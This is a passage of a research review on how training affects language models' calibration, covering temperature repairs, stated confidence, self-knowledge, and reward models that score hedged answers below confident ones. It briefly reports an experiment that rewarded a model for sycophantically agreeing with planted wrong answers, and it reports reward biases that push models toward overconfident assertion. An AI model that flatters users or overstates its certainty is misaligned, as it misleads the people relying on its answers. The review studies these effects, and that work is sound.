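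In what they call a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues then tested a policy trained from these base models with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Its calibration looked very poor, but dividing all its log-probabilities by the same temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different tests. This temperature turns probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 into about 0.68, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.11. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

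This would be expected if training had mostly sharpened the base model's distribution, since adjusting the temperature can undo sharpening. An earlier result from the same company also suggests sharpening, because on a test of gender bias, preference-trained policies scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. However, Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix. Their policy dates from 2022, and developers have since made training much more elaborate.

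### Which stage does the damage

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, compared Meta's Llama base models (7 to 70 billion parameters) with the chat models Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat on seven tests, which covered subjects such as common sense, logic and film reviews. Averaged over the tests, every chat model had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than its base model.

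The comparison depends on how the researchers prompt the base model. Without worked examples, a base model often starts its reply with something other than an answer letter. If A, B, C and D together receive a probability of only 0.4, the model's measured confidence cannot exceed 0.4, however clearly it favours one option. This made base models look underconfident. With five worked examples in the prompt, the base models learned the format, and the largest of these models were well calibrated. The chat models were overconfident with or without examples.

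He and colleagues also measured 7-billion-parameter models after each stage of training, and found that confidence on MMLU rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, whether or not accuracy changed. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion about the last stage. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, they found that supervised fine-tuning on instructions and replies made LLaMA-7B's calibration worse, while RLHF left it roughly unchanged.

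Both groups therefore found damage to calibration before any reward model was involved. The argument that minimising log loss keeps a model calibrated covers only questions that resemble the training data. Supervised fine-tuning does minimise log loss, but on a few tens of thousands of example conversations that look little like MMLU, so the damage does not contradict the argument. Zhu and colleagues found more damage when another model had generated the training replies, and less when they trained only a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters. Both results would make sense if the damage came from fitting a narrow dataset too closely.

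A small experiment by He and colleagues shows more directly what harms calibration. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with answers in the form "(A)" or "(B)". One version learned only to produce the opening bracket, another learned only the letter, and a third learned both. They tested all three on MMLU, an unrelated benchmark. The bracket-only version was about as accurate and as well calibrated as the base model given worked examples in its prompt. The two versions trained on letters were overconfident.

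Training a model on which answer to choose can therefore make its confidence less reliable on unrelated questions, while training it only on the reply format can be almost harmless. He and colleagues know of no way to separate format from answer in free text, so they present the bracket-only training as a proof of concept.

Calibration appears to improve in some comparisons, but this can depend on how it is measured. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) compared base and instruction-tuned models from six families. ECE fell in some cases, such as OLMo-7B and Qwen-72B on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible ending for a short text. These decreases largely vanished when they used a measure that checks the probability of every option instead of only the chosen one. When they also took confidence from the option letters instead of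 the full text of each option, calibration error rose for every model on every test.

Oh and Hwang gave the models no worked examples. He et al. found that without such examples, base models are sometimes so underconfident that the chat version has the lower ECE, which may explain some of the apparent improvements.

The size of the increase depended heavily on the model. When confidence was taken from letters, OLMo-7B had the largest relative increase on every test and Qwen2-72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this stable ranking mainly to differences in training data and algorithms. That is plausible, but Qwen2-72B is also about ten times as large as OLMo-7B, and their comparison does not separate the effect of size from that of training.

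### Preference collapse and flattery

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the poor calibration of aligned models to preference collapse. A model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers tends to put almost all of a pair's combined probability on the preferred answer, which is more than the share of people who prefer it. Xiao and colleagues argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all the probability on one letter whether or not it is right.

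The exact solution of the penalised objective shows that collapse can happen even with a perfect reward model. If 70% of people prefer one of two answers, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy's odds become exp(0.85), so it gives the preferred answer 70% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With β = 0.1, the odds become exp(8.47), or almost 4,800 to 1.

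It is less certain that collapse on pairs of answers also explains overconfidence in option letters. Xiao and colleagues observe overconfidence on multiple-choice questions after preference training, but other causes could produce the same pattern. The duplicate-question experiment made a model overconfident without using preference pairs, so collapse cannot be the whole explanation.

Rewarding flattery might particularly harm calibration, because it trains a model to choose wrong answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. During reinforcement learning, the model earned 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 point for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging. Confident language earned up to 0.5 more. A control version learned correct answers to 3,000 trivia questions by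 supervised fine-tuning.

On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE was 0.097 for the starting model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the version trained to agree. Contrary to the paper's title, the increase of 0.006 over the starting model is not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Accuracy hardly changed either.

Flattery may still harm calibration despite the null result. The training lasted only 750 steps, and before it began the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo calls the starting model a base model but also describes resistance that came from instruction tuning. If that model had already gone through the training stages that usually raise confidence, further training may have had less room to worsen its calibration.

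Sahoo also tried matrix scaling, a more flexible correction than temperature scaling. It replaces each option's log-probability with a weighted sum of all four, plus a constant, so it can change which option ranks highest. After fitting on 200 questions, it reduced ECE on the other 800 from 0.107 to 0.042 for the version trained to agree, and from 0.101 to 0.060 for the starting model. Accuracy improved by 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Sahoo attributes the difference between 0.042 and the control's 0.037 to a lasting effect of the flattery reward, but this is hard to believe because the starting model, which was not trained on that reward, had a higher ECE than either.

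### Repairs and what they cost

A developer can choose a single temperature T by finding the value that gives the lowest log loss on questions with known answers. This takes almost no compute and leaves accuracy unchanged, but different questions need different temperatures.

He et al. applied the temperature of 2.5 from Anthropic's experiment to Llama-2-Chat 70B. This reduced ECE in 42 of the 57 MMLU subjects and increased it in the other 15. In professional law, where the model was badly overconfident, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.08. In jurisprudence it rose from 0.07 to 0.24, because there was little overconfidence to remove. Fitting a new temperature for each subject on five examples was unreliable, because five answers are too few to estimate the model's true accuracy well.

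They therefore fitted the temperature to make the chat model's probabilities match those of its base model, which doesn't require labelling answers as right or wrong. It was the only method they tried that improved calibration on all seven tests, though not in every MMLU subject. The method requires access to a well-calibrated base model, and many developers do not release their base models.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, add one small layer that uses the chat model's internal state to predict a separate temperature for each token. The layer is trained on ordinary instructions with good replies. It learns to raise the probability of the chat model's most likely token when that token matches the reply, and to spread probability evenly over the whole vocabulary when it doesn't. Changing the temperature never changes which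 token ranks first, so accuracy again stays the same.

On MMLU, this lowered the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.298 to 0.125, while using one temperature for all tokens lowered it only to 0.270. On TruthfulQA, the ECE fell from 0.507 to 0.197. The layer had not been trained on either test, so the correction carried over to new kinds of questions. The gain was much smaller for Qwen-7b-Chat on trivia questions, where ECE fell from 0.272 to 0.254.

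ECE can also improve while confidence values become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Llama-2-13b-Chat on trivia questions, the predicted temperatures reduced ECE from 0.150 to 0.061 but left the Brier score unchanged at 0.200. A single temperature reduced the Brier score to 0.185. Since the predicted temperatures improved calibration but not the Brier score, they must have made this separation worse.

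Xiao and colleagues change the model itself, in a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. The basic version trains the chat model on questions from the relevant field together with their correct answers. This mainly lowers its confidence in wrong answers. A second version adds an explicit correction, which repeats the following steps:

1. Sort the training questions into bins according to the model's confidence.
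2. Calculate the model's accuracy in each bin.
3. Train the model on the correct answers while also pulling its confidence towards the accuracy of its bin.

For instance, if the model is right on 70% of the questions in its 0.9–1 confidence bin, training pulls its confidence on those questions towards 0.7. Xiao and colleagues report that their approach reduced ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065 across several models and preserved or improved the models' abilities.

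They also argue that fine-tuning can restore calibration without reducing accuracy only up to a certain level of accuracy. Above that threshold, in their theory, a model can't be perfectly calibrated, so further fine-tuning has to trade accuracy against calibration. The threshold isn't universal, because a model that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero at any accuracy above chance.

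*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a calibration method meant to still work on unfamiliar questions. The method is bilevel, with one training problem nested inside another. In the inner problem, the model learns from example answers while each token in its vocabulary has its own temperature and a constant added to its score. The outer problem chooses these temperatures and constants to maximise the entropy of the model's predictions on other inputs. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1.39 when four options are equally likely.

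Maximising entropy alone would make the model spread its probability evenly. The inner problem prevents this because a model that spreads its probability too widely fits the example answers badly. Solving both problems exactly would take far too much computation for a large model, so Jin and colleagues take a few ordinary training steps and use the remaining improvement to estimate how far the model is from solving the inner problem. When they alternated between the two aims without using this estimate to link them, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 25.8%, about what random guessing among four options would give.

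The table compares the repairs on 3,000 multiple-choice questions after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and replies. It gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

| Chat model | No repair | One temperature | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | Bilevel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 (66.8%) | 0.251 (66.8%) | 0.171 (64.1%) | 0.105 (64.5%) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 (44.7%) | 0.095 (44.7%) | 0.175 (42.2%) | 0.038 (45.0%) |
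| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 (59.7%) | 0.061 (59.7%) | 0.181 (62.5%) | 0.088 (59.0%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 (59.8%) | 0.274 (59.8%) | 0.204 (49.3%) | 0.082 (51.6%) |

Using a single temperature worsened calibration in two of the four models. The bilevel method improved it in all four, but Mistral lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. Jin and colleagues allowed such losses because they chose settings for low ECE as long as accuracy stayed above 80% of its original level. Llama's average on five general language tests also fell by 5.8 points, while Vicuna's and OLMo's barely changed. Results for Llama and Mistral varied noticeably between repeated runs.

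When the researchers could fit each repair on questions like those in the test, the single temperature brought ECE down to between 0.022 and 0.059 for all four models without reducing accuracy, and the bilevel method did not beat it on any of them. A developer who knows which questions a model will receive has little reason to use anything more complicated, but a general chat assistant receives questions of every kind.

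Calibration-aware fine-tuning did surprisingly badly in these tests. Its ECE stayed near 0.24 even on familiar kinds of questions, compared with the 0.024 to 0.065 that Xiao and colleagues had reported. Four of the five people who wrote the newer paper also worked on the older one, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in data or settings may, but until someone finds the cause, the earlier figures look optimistic.

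### What the letters leave out

Nearly all of these results come from multiple-choice questions, where confidence is unusually easy to measure because the model sees every candidate answer and each one corresponds to a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated probabilities without this format, because an answer's probability would be split among its different wordings.

To answer a question with lettered options, a model only has to judge which option is better than the others, not whether any of them is true. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter base model chose that option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. The same model was fairly well calibrated when asked whether a single proposed answer was true or false, at least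 for answers taken from existing tests. It had more trouble judging its own answers and, without worked examples, usually gave them a probability of being true close to 50%.

Jin and colleagues measured confidence in free-form answers to trivia questions as the share of sampled replies with the same meaning, much as Nakkiran and colleagues did. The four models ranked differently on these answers than on multiple-choice questions. Vicuna had the lowest ECE of the four on multiple-choice questions, at 0.058, and the highest on free-form answers, at 0.142. Mistral's ECE was 0.335 on multiple-choice questions and 0.074 on free-form answers. The two tests differed in their questions as well as their format, but the results still show that good calibration on multiple-choice questions does not guarantee good calibration when a model writes its own answer.

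The calibration fixes did not transfer reliably either. Training on a different set of questions with the bilevel method lowered the average free-form ECE from 0.085 to 0.067, but calibration-aware fine-tuning on those questions raised it to 0.111, even with its main setting tuned for each model.

There is some evidence that the damage to calibration extends beyond multiple choice. Zhu and colleagues also tested ordinary text prediction and the recall of names from Wikipedia, and found that calibration changed in much the same way on all three tasks. They scored only one token at a time, such as the first token of a name. This avoids the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways, but it provides little evidence about calibration on longer answers, such as a paragraph of advice.

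### Missing figures for current models

Almost every model in these studies is small or several years old, and developers have not supplied the missing results for large, recent models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no published calibration results for nine model families. Six of these (DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3) have weights that anyone can download, so outsiders can measure their token probabilities. The two researchers consulted Anthropic's document in May 2026, so their review leaves out models that the company released later that year.

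## What models say when asked how sure they are

Users of a chat assistant can't see its token probabilities, but they can ask it how sure it is. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable these replies are. They asked five chat models of the time 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. None of the models had extra training in stating probabilities.

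In the simplest prompt, the researchers asked the model for one guess and the probability that it was right. In other prompts, they asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and kept the guess with the highest probability. They also tried asking for the confidence in a second message, after the model had answered. In another version, the model chose from phrases running from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", which the researchers turned into numbers using a survey of 123 people.

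Token probabilities were unavailable for most of these models, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from the agreement among ten sampled answers to each question. The table gives the ECE on the science questions.

| Model | Agreement among ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
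| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

The paper by Tian and colleagues is known for finding that stated confidence often cuts calibration error in half. The result depends a good deal on how many guesses the model is asked to give. With one guess, the error fell by half or more in only 3 of the 15 combinations of model and test, all three on trivia. With four guesses, it did so in 8. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Dividing probability among several guesses may also simply lower the probability given to the top one.

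### Better than a poor baseline

GPT-4's stated confidence on TruthfulQA had an ECE of 0.350 with one guess, against 0.445 for agreement among samples, so it was better calibrated but still very poor. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 questions, its samples agree 95% of the time and it writes "80%" after every answer. The stated figure is off by 0.20 and the sampled one by 0.35, so stated confidence is much closer to the model's accuracy but still far too high. Tian and colleagues claimed only that stated confidence is better calibrated than the sampled kind, which is consistent with the evidence that preference training makes models overconfident.

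The baseline was also somewhat unfair to the Claude models. Tian and colleagues sampled them at their default setting, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.7 would therefore come out every time, and the model's confidence in it would appear to be 1.

Lower calibration error did not always mean a more useful signal. For Claude 1 on trivia, asking for one guess reduced ECE from 0.074 to 0.049, but a separate measure of how well confidence identifies the right answers also fell, from 0.915 to 0.839. For phrases such as "almost certain", the researchers replaced the probabilities people gave in a survey with the accuracy GPT-4 achieved when it used each phrase on other questions. This reduced its ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.241 to 0.082. On questions built around misconceptions, GPT-4 was apparently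 right much less often when it said "almost certain" than the people in the survey would have assumed.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that models often stated too much confidence, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated, according to the summary in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Xiong and colleagues suspected that the overconfidence arose because models imitate how people express certainty. Leng and colleagues later pointed to reward models that give confident answers higher scores.

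Later work cited in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Confidence this uniform can't separate right answers from wrong ones well, even in favourable circumstances. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and states 95% confidence in 90 of its answers. If the ten answers it doubts are all wrong, another 20 wrong answers still have the same stated confidence as the correct ones, and the AUROC is only 0.67.

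### More confident in an answer of its own

Chat models receive a conversation as turns marked as the user's or the model's own, and a researcher can write anything into either kind. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used this to separate a model's confidence in an answer from any extra confidence it has because the answer is marked as its own.

The experiment covered six open chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each MMLU question, the researchers placed each of the four options separately in either the model's turn or the user's. They then measured the probability of the token "true" when they asked whether the answer was correct, along with two forms of stated confidence: a percentage and a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

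All three measures of confidence were higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. On average, the probability of "true" rose by 16 percentage points, the stated percentage by 18 and the phrases by 27. Expected calibration error rose by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. The increases varied widely between models. For stated percentages, the increase was 35 points in Qwen3-30B and under 2 in Llama-70B. The effect also appeared, though it was mostly smaller, on school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, the three measures rose by 8, 11 and 22 points on MMLU.

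Sycophancy would produce the opposite result, since a sycophantic model should be more confident in the user's answer. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer presented as its own as more likely to be correct because it would normally have generated that answer itself. This inference is reasonable in ordinary use, where a model usually writes the option to which it assigns the highest probability, but it fails here because a researcher wrote the answer. The model would not have ranked at least three of the four options for each question first, so the figures may not apply to answers that a model chose itself.

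The comparison also has a small flaw. In the percentage test, one prompt asks how confident the model is that "your answer" is correct, and the other asks about "the answer". Some of the difference could come from this wording rather than from whose turn the answer appears in.

An older result supports the same conclusion. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for one answer to a trivia question and then asked for its confidence in a second message, ECE was 0.131, compared with 0.068 when it gave both at once. This support is weak at best, because asking for confidence separately made almost no difference when the model gave two guesses.

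Moving the answer into the user's turn requires no retraining, and in some cases it brought calibration back to the base model's level. The models were still overconfident, since their probabilities for the four options added up to well over 100%.

The same study shows that stated confidence isn't always the better signal. Across the six chat models, the average ECE on MMLU was about 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for the probability of "true". Tian and colleagues had found the reverse for GPT-3.5 on trivia. Both results can be right, because the models in the later study are mostly much smaller and had to judge every option, including the three wrong ones. The base models' stated percentages were already poorly calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.39, and later training made them worse.

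### Figures for newer models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, the wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Always guessing at random and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

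The best models were not overconfident here. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, and on the unknowable ones the stronger models tended to state 25% but guessed right more often. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this rests on a difference in Brier score between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 that disappears when the scores are rounded to three decimals. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it is not ideal for separating the two.

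The same models appear much worse calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale AI, which helped to create the exam, asks each model for its confidence and computes a root-mean-square calibration error. This measure squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the company's figures from 18 February 2026. The last column below is 100 minus the model's accuracy, which is the error it would have if it had claimed 100% confidence every time.

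| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |

The errors shrink from the bottom of the table to the top, in large part because a model that gets more questions right has less room to be overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Pro, joint best on the 200 unpublished questions, came close to claiming certainty on every question in this table. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro were more cautious, and some earlier reasoning models apparently were too. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower calibration errors for those two models than for their predecessors.

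Mistakes in the exam probably inflate these figures a little. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. A correct, confident reply to a question with a wrong official answer is counted as an overconfident error. But these mistakes could hardly explain gaps of 50 points across the whole exam. The exam's difficulty matters more, because a model that writes "90%" for every question will look well calibrated on a test where it gets 90% right and badly overconfident on one where it gets 40% right.

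Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test and uses a successor, HLE-Diamond. For models from the summer of 2026, calibration figures come from narrower tests, and they vary. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audits how models answer questions as agents. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Its stated confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely and was close to calibrated, except for mild overconfidence when the relevant evidence was buried.

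GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on average when it had to tell AI-generated portraits from real photographs. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.1 points, compared with 29 points for Llama 4 Maverick. But GPT-5.6 Sol was only 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. That gap was among the better results in the study, though a user would struggle to tell from it which answers were right.

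*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on identifying which answer a 17-year-old had written. In five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher on wrong answers. It depended mainly on which model was answering. This is a single, unusual judgement task, and I wouldn't expect the result to hold for trivia or arithmetic.

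### Underestimating what they can do

Confidence in one answer differs from an estimate of overall ability. For example, a model could predict that it will get 40% of an exam right, state 95% confidence in each answer, and then get 75% right. It would have underestimated its score by 35 points and been overconfident in its individual answers by 20 points.

Recent models seem to underestimate their overall capability. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports quick experiments from December in which frontier models, without the instructions that normally tell them their name, could identify their family but not their size or version. When asked to place themselves on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, recent models generally guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, although Haiku is Anthropic's line of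 small models.

Letting the models search the web and run code to test themselves barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out where its knowledge ended and concluded that it must have been released later than it had assumed. Variengien suspects that the models' views of their own abilities come mainly from text about older AI systems, and much less from the millions of hard problems they solved in training. That would explain why the estimates lag behind what the models can do, but the experiments don't test it directly.

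The 2025 version of *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that all the models tested, which were from an earlier generation, were overconfident about which tasks they could accomplish, though most distinguished feasible from infeasible tasks somewhat better than chance. Several became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. Experiencing failure made most models only slightly less overconfident.

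Models can also say they don't know individual facts that they do know. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as month-end share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, compared with about 27% expected by chance. If those percentages describe the same set of facts, GPT-5 was right on almost all the facts it claimed to know.

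### What the reply depends on

The way a model is asked how certain it is can greatly change its answer. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) put one model in situations where it should have been uncertain and asked about its certainty in different ways. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to give a number, usually choosing the top of the scale.

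Nie found a similar effect with instructions. Telling a model to answer as of a past date removed most of its claims to know what happened afterwards, but its accuracy stayed the same, so it was still using knowledge that it mostly no longer reported having.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that stated confidence depends both on whether a model registers its own uncertainty and on whether it expresses that uncertainty accurately. A poor score alone does not show which of these went wrong. A good score is also ambiguous, because a model could learn that questions about obscure dates are hard and lower its confidence on them without using any information about its own state.

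Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a convincing test of introspection must be one a model can't pass using cues in the input. In one well-known experiment, models predicted labels derived from their own internal states, but simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) re-ran a different family of experiments on many models, called the results "fairly messy" and found that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. Stated confidence can still be useful if it comes from cues in the question, but then it isn't a reading of the model's internal state, and it may be wrong when a hard question looks easy.

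*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared the probabilities that the model EF-8B stated in its forecasts with estimates that the researchers extracted from its internal activations. Forecasts stated at 93% came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 75% came true only 44% of the time. The extracted estimates were better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093, but both ranked the forecasts about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The stated probabilities were mainly too high, which a simple rescaling could largely correct. On the questions from Al Jazeera, however, their AUROC dropped to 0.587, which rescaling cannot improve if it preserves their order.

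## How reward models score confidence and admitted ignorance

A common explanation for overconfident chat models is that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, the reward model learns to score such answers lower, and reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards confident assertion. *The Polite Liar* (2025) presents this explanation as settled, but each step needs its own evidence. A reward model could penalise hedging that raters don't mind, and a policy could become overconfident without any reward model.

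### Anthropic's reward models and "I don't know"

The reward models of Bai and colleagues gave well-calibrated predictions of crowdworkers' choices, though those trained on mixed helpful and harmless data were slightly under-confident. The researchers had excluded comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so this result covers fairly clear choices. Calibration also does not correct a bias that raters share. If 80% of people would choose a confident wrong answer over an honest "I don't know", a perfectly calibrated reward model scores the wrong answer about 1.4 points higher.

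The reward model was less accurate when both answers in a pair had high scores. Bai and colleagues give three reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. Similar scores would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated reward model, because people would choose the higher-scoring answer only 55% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2. The drop in accuracy still matters for training, because a policy's answers move into this high-scoring range as it improves. The researchers therefore expected diminishing returns from further training and collected fresh comparisons from newer policies roughly every week.

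They also tried their reward models on a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The reward models picked the better answer 86% of the time, compared with a reported human average of 75%. The largest reward model was confidently wrong on three pairs. In each, it scored a thorough, polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance.

In the worst case, a user asked for help understanding how American presidential elections work, and the reward model strongly favoured the worse of two replies. That reply claimed to quote a government website in explaining the Electoral College, but it said there are 270 electors and a candidate needs at least 250, when there are 538 and a candidate needs 270. The better reply apologised for not knowing and suggested a Google search.

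Many people would probably make the same choice unless they knew the numbers, because the honest reply contains no information about elections. Bai and colleagues offer another explanation, that the misleading reply was probably out of distribution, because Anthropic's researchers wrote it and the reward models had been trained only on text from language models. Three examples can't show whether the reward models penalise admissions of ignorance or favour detailed or unfamiliar writing. Large policies trained with these reward models did improve on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but that version tests whether a model picks the true answer, not whether it admits that it doesn't know.

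### Hedged answers score lower

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested wording by itself. They used an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply was only an opening, such as "I think it's", and named no capital. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw similar openings from a fictional assistant and chose between relying on its answer and looking the answer up later.

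| Opening of the reply | Average reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("The answer is") | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic ("I'm sure it's") | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") | −1.86 | 10% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the average scores for plain and hedged openings predicts that the plain opening would be preferred 99.7% of the time. The reward model also scored emphatic openings more than 3 points below plain ones, although people relied on the two about equally, so it did not simply reward confidence. A policy trained on these scores would learn to state its answers without saying how confident it is, which readers take as a sign of certainty.

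People can choose not to rely on a hedged answer without disliking it. A reader who looks something up after "I'm not sure" is using the hedge as intended. When the fictional assistant hedged only its wrong answers, participants averaged 97% accuracy in deciding when to rely on it. The reward model gave its lowest scores to this kind of hedged wording.

Unfinished sentences are unusual inputs for a reward model, so these scores might not be a good guide to how it scores complete answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested complete answers on five reward models, including the one that Zhou and colleagues had used and the leader of the RewardBench 2 ranking. Each model scored the same answer after "The answer is" and after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Ideally, a reward model able to do the task would score a direct right answer highest,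 then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one.

All five reward models favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones, so the penalty for hedging is not limited to one old model. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues could remove much of it without retraining. A reward model computes its score from a list of internal numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then replaced h with

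h − (p · h) p

which deletes the part of h that lies along the hedging direction. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. After the change, each reward model tended to score direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where it had not. The reward models apparently held some information about when a hedge was appropriate, but a general penalty had masked it. These tests covered the scores and not a policy trained on them.

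### From a biased reward to an overconfident model

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, looked for the same bias in trained policies. They first compared two open models before and after preference training, one trained with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The models answered common-sense questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Their ratings varied before preference training, but afterwards most were near the top of the scale.

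To test whether reward models could be responsible, the researchers took pairs of answers from RewardBench, an earlier test set that labels one answer in each pair as better. They added a prompt explaining the confidence scale and attached a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers. They chose ratings at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

| What the reward model compared | Which answer tended to score higher |
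|---|---|
| Better and worse answer, no confidence lines | The better answer |
| Better answer with low confidence, worse answer with high | The worse answer won far more often than without the lines |
| The same better answer with high and low confidence | The high-confidence copy |
| The same worse answer with high and low confidence | The high-confidence copy |

The last comparison is the clearest evidence of bias. It pairs two copies of a bad answer that differ only in the confidence line, so the reward model should give the higher score to the copy with the low confidence rating.

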